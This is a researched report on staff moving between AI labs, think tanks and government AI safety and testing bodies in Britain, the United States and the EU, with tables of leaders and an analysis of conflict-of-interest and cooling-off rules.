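The table covers 12 people who, according to announcements or public biographies, have held one of these roles at the institute since 2023: chair, director, chief officer, research director, deputy director or head of a function. Konstantin Sietzy's details come from his conference biography, AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, and Antony Declercq's come from his visiting fellow profile, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Antony Declercq*.

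| Person | Senior post at the institute | Employer before joining | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor | In post |
| Ollie Ilott | Founding director | Prime Minister's office | Head of the government's AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | DSIT | In post |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Civil service | In post |
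| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Vice-chair, and part-time at Hoover |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind | In post |
| Christopher Summerfield | Research director | Oxford | In post |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford, where he kept his job | Not among the leaders listed in mid-2026 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | Left by February 2024 |
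| Konstantin Sietzy | Deputy director | EU AI Office, briefly, after McKinsey | In post |
| Antony Declercq | Head of institutional strategy | UK culture department | In post |

Six of the 12 came directly from public bodies, two from labs and two from universities. The other two were an investor and the head of a nonprofit. Three of the 12 had worked with a lab, counting Summerfield's earlier work with DeepMind. All three are among the five people who have held the top research and technology posts. The biographies of the seven people in other posts list no lab jobs, although Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic.

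These proportions may not apply to the rest of the staff. The 12 are a small part of an organisation with more than 100 technical employees, and the institute does not appear to publish a full list of its senior posts. Directors are also more likely than research engineers to have official biographies, which would make the institute look more like an ordinary government department than it is.

The AI Security Institute's home page mentions "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Leung, Irving and Summerfield would be enough to make that true, so the phrase is little evidence of where the other 100 or so staff came from, though it could give readers the impression that many came from those three organisations.

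### Where people go

Of the 12, Ilott and Beaumont moved to other government jobs, and Leung now works part-time at a think tank while keeping a role at the institute. Chowdhury and the institute agreed in early 2024 to find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could focus on her other projects. None of the four is known to have joined a lab. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the research programme, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months.

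Matt Clifford, who advised the institute but wasn't on its staff, made the clearest move to a lab. He was the first vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, and he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America.

Researchers' departures are much harder to trace, because the early progress reports described new arrivals at length but mentioned few people who had left. Many more people must have left than are publicly named. A 2024 job advert for the AI Safety Institute offered a post of 12 to 24 months, as a loan or secondment. If only a quarter of 100 technical staff had two-year terms, about 12 would finish every year. Some would renew, but The New York Times found staff who described their work as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

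No published count shows how many staff who leave the institute go to labs, think tanks or organisations of their own. This is the largest gap in the evidence on the institute, because the two explanations for close ties differ most clearly over where staff go next. The prospect of a well-paid lab job would be less of a worry if most researchers went on to universities or other public bodies than if most returned to the companies whose models they had tested.

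Staff exchanges between governments also make departures harder to track, because someone on a secondment could appear to have left without changing employer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the British and Canadian institutes agreed in May 2024 to create routes for secondments. In 2025, Britain and the United States said they would exchange staff too.

### How the institute attracts people from labs

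The taskforce said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and admitted that it couldn't match the labs' pay. According to The New York Times, staff below the most senior level earn up to £145,000, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

The institute pays far more than the usual civil service salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a copy of one of the institute's job adverts, lists a £145,000 package made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". At the lowest of the five levels, packages start at £65,000, of which £35,720 is base salary. The allowance is around half of the total at every level. Employer pension contributions are also generous, at nearly 29%, but they apply only to the base salary.

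The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet civil service nationality rules. This opens the technical jobs to staff from American labs and may be one reason for the split between scientists from industry and officials from government. Some jobs still need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain.

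Hogarth and his colleagues also tried to make the institute feel familiar to people from technology companies. They called it a start-up inside government, promised to hire at start-up speed and announced an office in San Francisco. The institute also has a budget of £66 million a year, priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and access to some leading models before their release. Few places outside the labs offer safety researchers that combination.

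### Shares and outside interests

The taskforce promised in 2023 that all its appointments would follow DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy. Hogarth's investments were the most obvious problem. The terms of his appointment required him to give up his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, which were directly related to the taskforce's work. He sold his Anthropic stake at a price based on the date he became chair, so he didn't benefit from any later increase.

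Hogarth gave up a large potential gain by selling his stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in mid-2026 that its value could soon reach $900 billion, or 225 times as much. An early shareholder would have gained less than that because the company issued new shares in the meantime. The sale also removed Hogarth's direct financial interest in the success of a company whose models his institute tests.

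The rules for advisers were less strict. DSIT's terms for one government AI adviser required the person to make reasonable efforts to sell a stake in Faculty, a private British AI company, and to stay out of public procurement decisions. The adviser could keep certain passive minority investments in funds. The terms provided for further discussion if the stake had not been sold after six months.

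Outsiders often can't check whether such arrangements are adequate. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the department released only part of the information when asked for the declarations of Clifford and another Faculty shareholder with a public role. Democracy for Sale later obtained a list showing that Clifford had interests in almost 500 technology firms (*Revealed*). His public register had left out several AI businesses, including a £40 million investment fund. Clifford may have declared all his interests to officials without the public being able to see them.

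He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, after moving to Anthropic. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the dual role a "clear conflict of interest". The committee asked what assessment the government had made and how it would keep commercially valuable information at ARIA from reaching Anthropic.

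Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after starting at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that Clifford described this as his own decision, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Officials had reviewed and accepted the arrangement, and it ended only after it became public.

### Rules on leaving government

The Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that ministers and officials take after they leave government. The rules can require a cooling-off period, during which a person may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues. The taskforce confirmed in 2023 that the rules would apply to its appointees at the end of their terms.

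The main questions when someone applies are whether the new job could look like a reward for decisions made in office and whether inside information would give the employer an advantage. Both applied when Michelle Donelan, who had been the minister responsible for the taskforce, took a role at the consultancy Fullbrook Strategies. According to the official advice, nothing suggested that the role was a reward, but she had seen sensitive information that could benefit companies interested in her former policy areas.

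Departures to AI labs are especially awkward for the institute, because a researcher who has tested unreleased models from several labs could join one of them knowing confidential details about its rivals. A long cooling-off period would reduce that risk but discourage lab staff from joining the institute, particularly those who expect to stay for only a year or two.

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the jobs ministers and the most senior officials could take after leaving government, but it could not punish people who ignored its advice. The government then abolished the committee and divided its work between the Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission. This probably changed little for most of the institute's researchers, because departments already handled applications from less senior staff. Under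 that arrangement, the body that needs to recruit from industry also helps decide how easily people can go back.

Labs hire former politicians mainly for their knowledge of government, so they are a different flow from researchers. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic. George Osborne, a former finance minister, has joined OpenAI. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that the advisory committee banned Sunak and Booth-Smith from lobbying for two years. The ban limits their use of old contacts, but a company can still benefit from their understanding of how ministers and officials make decisions.

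### A secondment back to the same desk

Rules for people who leave government don't easily fit someone who formally leaves but continues in the same job. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes such a case in DSIT, though outside the AI Security Institute. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy founded by the former Prime Minister, hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to DSIT to do the same work.

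A ban on lobbying former colleagues would have had little effect here, since the secondee was working with them again. openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole. It also reported that the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation founded by Oracle billionaire Larry Ellison, had sent senior staff to the department, and that Faculty had placed an employee there.

DSIT may simply have wanted to keep someone who knew the programme and would have been hard to replace. But the person now had an outside employer with its own interest in AI policy, and might depend on that employer for their next job.

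The 2023 taskforce used secondments too. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded, to help design tests of AI's social effects. In that case, the taskforce's first progress report listed their names, their employer and the work they would do.

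## Who moved between RAND, the US government and the AI labs?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow staff from universities and many nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Companies aren't eligible, so an AI lab can't use the Act to place an employee in government. The Biden White House used the Act to hire one of its main AI advisers.

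### Matheny, Buchanan and RAND

Jason Matheny ran the US intelligence agencies' research funding body before he founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Ben Buchanan directed work on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022 and hired Buchanan to help shape AI policy, an appointment that the Washington Examiner uncovered. Matheny then became chief executive of RAND.

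RAND began in the 1940s as a research project for the US air forces and still does much of its work for the government, so a former official leading it is not unusual. Jeff Alstott, another White House technology adviser, moved to RAND and became the founding director of its centre on technology and security policy.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the public paid for the posting, not CSET's donors. The alleged conflict of interest arises from CSET's funding. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, almost all of its funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House.

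Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made a broader complaint in letters to federal agencies in 2024, arguing that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny, but its article contains none.

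The newspaper's main example of a policy that suited Anthropic is the restriction on advanced chip exports to China, which Buchanan helped design. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. The example is weak evidence of influence, because the first controls date from October 2022, when Anthropic was less than two years old and had no public product. Limiting Chinese rivals' access to chips also helps American labs generally, so Anthropic had its own reasons to support the controls later. The article also points out that donors often fund people who already agree with them, which would produce the same overlap without anyone giving instructions.

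### The 2023 executive order

RAND's most important reported contribution to AI policy came after Matheny took over. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the executive order on AI that Biden signed that October. Politico relied on an unnamed AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of a RAND staff meeting. It linked RAND to the order's requirements that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

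In the recording, Matheny told staff that security officials were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for analyses. Critics saw RAND as promoting its funder's priorities. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials who already worry about catastrophic risk tend to ask a research group that shares their worry.

RAND was not the only contributor to Biden's executive order on AI. An administration official told TIME that Elizabeth Kelly, then an economic policy adviser to Biden, had worked on the order from the beginning. The order also covered civil rights, privacy and employment, which RAND was not said to have pushed. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

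### Think tank leaders as Anthropic trustees

When Biden signed the order, Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five members and can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. It is meant to make Anthropic weigh the public interest against shareholders' interests. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, although Anthropic's board chose the first five.

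Matheny resigned from the trust in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique of the arrangement. He left before the trust elected its first director in May 2024, so he never used its main power. But for a few months he led a think tank that was advising the government on rules for AI labs while holding a formal role in governing one.

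Other think tank leaders have since become trustees. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, became a trustee in January 2026. Anthropic later announced that he had left the trust to become its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy work and government relations.

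Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the trust's safeguards. A trustee with no shares in the company can still have a financial interest in it, because the company could offer that person a job. Nothing in the announcement suggests he had the job in mind while he was a trustee, but future trustees will know that such a move is possible.

Counts of personnel flows can also easily miss trusteeships. Matheny never worked for Anthropic, so a table of career moves would show him going from a think tank to government and back to a think tank, with no link to a lab.

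### The testing institute's first leaders

The executive order's most lasting product was the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing institute that the Commerce Department set up within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2024 the department named Kelly as the institute's first director. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI team leader who had advised the British taskforce, joined that April as head of AI safety. After leaving OpenAI he had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, and he was an Anthropic trustee until April 2024.

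The American institute therefore split its top jobs between an official and a former lab scientist, as the British one did. Christiano's career fits both explanations of close ties unusually well. Few people had his experience of testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and he had gained it at a lab, at a nonprofit close to the labs and as a trustee of a third organisation whose models his new employer would test.

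Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. Concordia's speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her later post as head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic.

Kelly joined Anthropic after her institute had made an agreement with the company, but that sequence alone doesn't show that she favoured it. OpenAI made the same kind of agreement, the agreements gave the government access that it had no power to demand, and she left after a change of president. Her new job also seems to be about how people use Anthropic's models, not about relations with her former agency. Kelly was the first director of the American institute, and no director of the British institute is known to have moved to a lab.

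### Why did Collin Burns leave?

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it, but he was out of the job within days.

There are two accounts of what happened. According to the Commerce Department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department selected Burns but picked someone else while he was still being onboarded. An official thanked him for being willing to serve.

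The other account comes from The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In this version, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his Anthropic ties and reports that he held the job for four days.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had really started, but they may not conflict on why he left, because the department gave no reason for its decision. The second account also fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court.

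It is harder to see how the White House could have been surprised, because Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, according to MeriTalk. If the Post is right, the Commerce Department either didn't tell the White House or didn't expect it to object.

Neither explanation fits this case well in its simple form. The government first chose a specialist from the labs, as the scarcity account predicts, then dropped him because of where he had worked. This doesn't show that it was guarding against capture, because the reported objection was to Anthropic and not to his earlier employer, OpenAI. Officials seem to have worried about his loyalty to a company they were fighting rather than his ties to industry in general. Meanwhile, another part of the government, the National Security Agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

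### A centre without a permanent director

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no reported background at an AI lab. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Before that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and worked at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

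Burns's removal and Fall's resignation left the centre without a settled leader in a year when its work mattered more than before, though neither is much evidence of the labs' power over it. In June, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models over fears about their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong, but the public had to rely on the company's summary of the government's test.

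By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which fits the confusion over Burns. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier, at about the time of Burns's removal.

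This new chain of command was also unstable. Cairncross lost his job in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a less formal version of the move. Two unnamed former officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

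Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support, perhaps out of public spirit or perhaps because it is comfortable with the body that tests its models.

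If the critics are right, industry could influence the centre without hiring or placing anyone there. A company with good access to the White House would only need to persuade the people the centre reports to. The centre's staff might have no ties to labs, and a study of their careers would not reveal this influence.

### Counting Biden officials at AI companies

The largest published list of moves from the US government to AI companies covers the Biden administration. When the Revolving Door Project launched this tracker on 3 August 2026, it had found 98 former senior officials, and a week later it reported more than 100. Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of firms. The first version included venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI start-ups, and the second added other investment firms.

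The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 former Biden officials hired by OpenAI, 14 by Anthropic and 9 by Meta. These three companies account for fewer than half of the people on the list. The rest went to other employers in the AI industry, which the group defines broadly enough that a move from the State Department to a chip maker counts the same as a move from the White House to a lab's policy team.

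The newsletter names 13 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the defence software company Palantir. Nine had worked at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Security Council. Katrina Mulligan, for example, held a senior Pentagon post and now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer helped set up Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The newsletter doesn't connect any of the 13 with the AI Safety Institute.

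Labs seem to have hired both these officials and the British politicians largely for their knowledge of government, including how it buys technology. The newsletter may overstate this pattern because its examples were chosen to show what companies gain from such hires.

The tracker covers officials from one party, so its figures can't show whether Democrats or Republicans are more likely to join AI companies. This scope suits the group's campaign over the next Democratic president's appointments. The group covers the Trump administration separately in a series of profiles called "AI Villains".

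The missing denominator matters just as much, because whether the percentage looks alarming or reassuring would depend on the comparison group. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, and 100 people would be 2.5% of that number. They would be nearly 8% of the roughly 1,300 posts that need Senate approval. Neither figure is a real estimate, because the list includes people from outside both groups and more than one person can hold a post during a four-year term.

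The Revolving Door Project argues that even officials who lost their jobs when Trump took office could have found plenty of work outside both AI and government relations, so choosing an AI company is still revealing. This argument would be more convincing with a comparison to other industries. If officials from the previous two administrations had joined banks or drug companies at the same rate, the AI figures would show an ordinary revolving door in a new industry.

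### From Trump's government to OpenAI

At least two prominent members of Trump's second administration have also gone to OpenAI. Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser in the White House science office and helped shape the administration's early AI policy. At OpenAI he leads a new team, Strategic Futures, which works on policy for advanced AI and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*.

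Ball had publicly criticised both the industry and the government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company expected some disagreement and wanted Ball to test its thinking. Ball said the chance to shape a new kind of institution attracted him. A lab can benefit from hiring a critic by learning from the criticism or by facing less of it in public, and only Ball's later work could show which happened. He had spent time at a think tank between leaving the White House and joining OpenAI, so a count based on each person's previous employer would miss his move from government to a lab.

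Dan Driscoll resigned as secretary of the army in September 2026 after reported clashes with the defence secretary, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that he would be its senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He will advise on how governments can use advanced AI for defence and help OpenAI's staff understand what national security bodies need.

Gwanhoo Lee, an academic at American University, saw Driscoll's appointment as part of a trend in which OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and win business from it (Rogelberg, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, 2026). An earlier example is Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Driscoll had pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning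 its own, which could help companies like OpenAI, but he might have done so simply because custom software is slow and expensive.

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan came from venture capital to lead much of Trump's early AI policy. Sacks left the role in early 2026 to join the president's council of science advisers, and Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A study limited to labs, think tanks and public bodies would leave out both men.

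### What the law forbids

Federal law restricts what people may do in office and whom they may contact afterwards, but it seldom stops anyone from taking a job. The main rules are:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts | Current officials | Work on specific matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse, outside employer or prospective employer | While in office |
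| Impartiality | Current officials | Work on matters in which a recent employer is a party | One year after leaving that employer |
| Same-matter ban | All former officials | Representing others to the government on a contract, case or similar matter they worked on | Permanently |
| Official responsibility | All former officials | The same, for matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
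| Senior cooling-off period | Senior former officials | Contacting their old department to seek action for someone else | One year |
| Longest cooling-off period | Cabinet members and the highest-paid White House staff | The same, plus contact with senior appointees across the executive branch | Two years |

All the American rules except the impartiality rule are criminal laws, which makes them much stricter than Britain's Business Appointment Rules in that respect. But they are weaker on job moves, because they mostly allow an official to start a new job the next day and advise colleagues behind the scenes, whereas Britain can ask an official to wait before starting.

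Burns's case shows why the rules for current officials are awkward for a testing institute. For a year after leaving Anthropic, he would normally have had to stay out of matters involving the company, such as a testing agreement, unless the department gave him permission. If he still held Anthropic shares, he would have had to sell them, get a waiver or avoid matters that affected their value. Officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax. But there are only a handful of leading labs to test, so a director who can't deal with one of them misses a large part of the institute's work. This may be another reason to prefer someone like Fall, although nobody involved has said so publicly.

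Christiano probably faced the same one-year rule over Anthropic, since he had just left its trust. Kelly faces the permanent ban. If she worked personally on the testing agreement with Anthropic, she can never represent the company to the government about it, but she can work for Anthropic on almost anything else. Driscoll can't contact the army to seek official action on OpenAI's behalf until about September 2027. If he had discussed the job while in office, he would have had to stay out of matters affecting the company.

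The one-year cooling-off period applies only to staff whose basic pay is above a threshold, currently a little under $200,000. A researcher at the testing institute who earns less could join a lab and immediately contact former colleagues about new matters. Presidents can set stricter rules for their appointees. Biden issued an order requiring an ethics pledge, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

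These rules also cover secondments, both during the posting and after it, because someone posted under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act counts as a federal employee for most ethics purposes. The home employer's interests also count as the person's own. However, an exemption lets people on leave from a university work on general policy that affects the university only as one of many institutions. Buchanan could therefore work on chip exports while Georgetown remained his employer.

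The law does not treat the interests of an employer's donors in the same way. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor held shares in Anthropic, funded CSET, and Buchanan worked on policies that Anthropic later supported, but no rule makes these links a legal conflict of interest. So even if Buchanan followed every rule, as he said, that doesn't answer Cruz's complaint, which was about influence the rules don't cover. Disclosure would help more than a ban, because barring anyone whose employer had a donor with AI investments would exclude many university researchers.

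Outsiders can also serve as special government employees, who work for up to 130 days a year and can keep their outside jobs. Rules on financial conflicts still apply to them, but the government can grant waivers. Sacks worked under this arrangement and received waivers for his investments in 2025. A count of people who changed workplace would include a full-time secondee from a university but miss a part-time adviser with a waiver, who may keep closer ties to industry.

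### The policy staff who don't register as lobbyists

Cooling-off rules focus on contact with officials, but most corporate policy staff are not registered lobbyists. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) estimated from LinkedIn profiles that about 167,000 people in the United States work on policy for companies, or 259,000 including regulatory compliance staff. Lobbying records for the same companies listed about 13,000 lobbyists, so policy staff outnumbered them by at least 13 to one.

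The researchers started with keywords in job titles, such as "public policy" and "government affairs". Many of these titles are misleading, so they used a language model to classify tens of thousands of job adverts and estimate how often each kind of title really involved policy. In a check of 500 adverts, the model's classifications matched the researchers' 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the results in a statistical model to estimate the chance that each person with a similar title worked on policy.

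The comparison with lobbyists is rough, because policy staff may spend much of their time on other things. When Hall and Sun sorted the adverts by main task, 42% were for compliance and only about 16% for advocacy with policymakers. If that 16% applied to all 259,000 people, about 41,000 would work mainly on advocacy, still three times the number of lobbyists. The gap is also smaller at big technology companies than across the whole economy. Meta averaged about 126 policy staff and 64 lobbyists, and Amazon 77 and 43.

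In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on its own federal lobbying and $1.54 million on outside firms, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million and $660,000, according to the Revolving Door Project. These totals exclude the cost of policy staff who write position papers, commission research or advise on products without lobbying anyone. A former official can do all of this work during a cooling-off period.

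Hall and Sun found that 1.8% of corporate policy staff had worked in government, compared with 70% of lobbyists and 0.4% of other employees. They conclude that companies hire policy staff mainly for expertise and lobbyists for their connections, which would make the revolving door a small part of how companies try to influence policy.

AI labs may be an exception. If OpenAI's policy team had the average share of former officials, the 22 people on the tracker would imply a team of about 1,250, nearly four times the size of the largest in the study. Some of the 22 may do other work, but even if only half were policy staff, the implied team would be almost twice the size of the largest. The tracker also counts only senior officials from one administration, so the number of former government employees at OpenAI is probably higher. Some difference is unsurprising, because the average policy worker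 in the study is more likely to prepare a drug company's regulatory filings than to discuss military uses of AI. But the comparison suggests that labs rely on former officials much more heavily than the typical corporate policy team does.

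## Who staffs the EU AI Office, and who drafted its code of practice?

Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the European Commission's AI Office can punish companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

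Ties to the labs therefore carry more risk at the AI Office. A former lab employee there might help decide whether to investigate their old employer and how large a fine to propose. But the same person might also be the first to notice that a company's answers are incomplete.

### A small enforcement staff

In 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's figure of 36 probably refers to the same unit.

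The safety unit shares most of the enforcement work with the regulation and compliance unit. Together they had 71 staff in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that they needed at least 200.

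### How the office recruits

The new posts are for contract agents, who are hired for one year at first and can stay for up to six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The call says conflict-of-interest rules apply but doesn't explain them.

Technology specialists can come from fields such as model training, alignment, security and auditing. The call is also open to social scientists who study AI's effects on society, so recruitment is not limited to the AI safety community. Experience of regulation is a bonus for these jobs. Lawyers need at least two years of relevant experience, either at a public authority or advising the companies that such authorities regulate.

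The citizenship rule excludes many specialists at American labs and, since Brexit, most British specialists. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface describes the pool of European AI talent as very small. Recent job adverts offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at top labs can earn millions. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Scarcity of talent is therefore at least as plausible an explanation in Brussels as in London, where the UK institute can pay more and hire almost any nationality for technical work.

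The Commission also employs permanent officials, who usually enter through competitions, and seconded national experts, who are on loan from their governments. It doesn't appear to publish how many of the AI Office's staff belong to each group. A breakdown would help because seconded experts can return to their home employer, while contract agents will eventually need a new job.

### Four known recruits

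Transformer names three people who joined the safety unit: Jan Brauner, its first staff member, who came from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK AI Security Institute. The job of chief scientific adviser was still vacant in autumn 2025, about nine months after applications closed. Politis reports that the office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

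These four people make up under 3% of the staff, and journalists probably chose them for their notable backgrounds, so they can't show what share of the office came from labs or think tanks. The Talos fellowship also lists the AI Office among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many went there.

Staff have moved between the AI Office and the UK institute in both directions. Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. One of them may be Konstantin Sietzy, who worked briefly at the AI Office and is now a deputy director at the institute.

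### The thirteen people who drafted the code

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, for companies that make general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting in four working groups, so their backgrounds may matter more to the content of the rules than those of the AI Office's staff.

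The table follows the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (September 2024). Anderljung's employer comes from his papers, because his biography mentions GovAI only in describing his past role as deputy director there.

| Person | Role | Main affiliation when appointed | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Board member, Spain's AI supervisory agency |
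| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, copyright | Goethe University Frankfurt | Former chair, European Copyright Society |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Stanford | None listed |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | University of Ottawa | None listed |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna | None listed |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Oxford | Founder, AI for People (nonprofit) |
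| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Independent | UK AI Safety Institute, DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, risk mitigation | University of Montreal and Mila | Scientific director, IVADO |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | KIRA Center (think tank) | Lead writer, international AI safety report |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | Cambridge, as a doctoral student | Adviser to UK technology secretary, Mila, start-ups |
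| Marietje Schaake | Chair, company governance | Stanford | Member of the European Parliament, 2009–2019 |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | GovAI | Secondment to UK Cabinet Office, EY Sweden |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, company governance | Stanford, as a doctoral student | Fellow, Harvard's Belfer Center |

None of the thirteen worked for a lab at the time. According to their biographies, one had worked for a lab earlier (Zacherl), two had worked for a think tank (Privitera and Anderljung), and three had worked for a government outside the EU (Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung). That is four people in all, and the other nine had worked for none of these.

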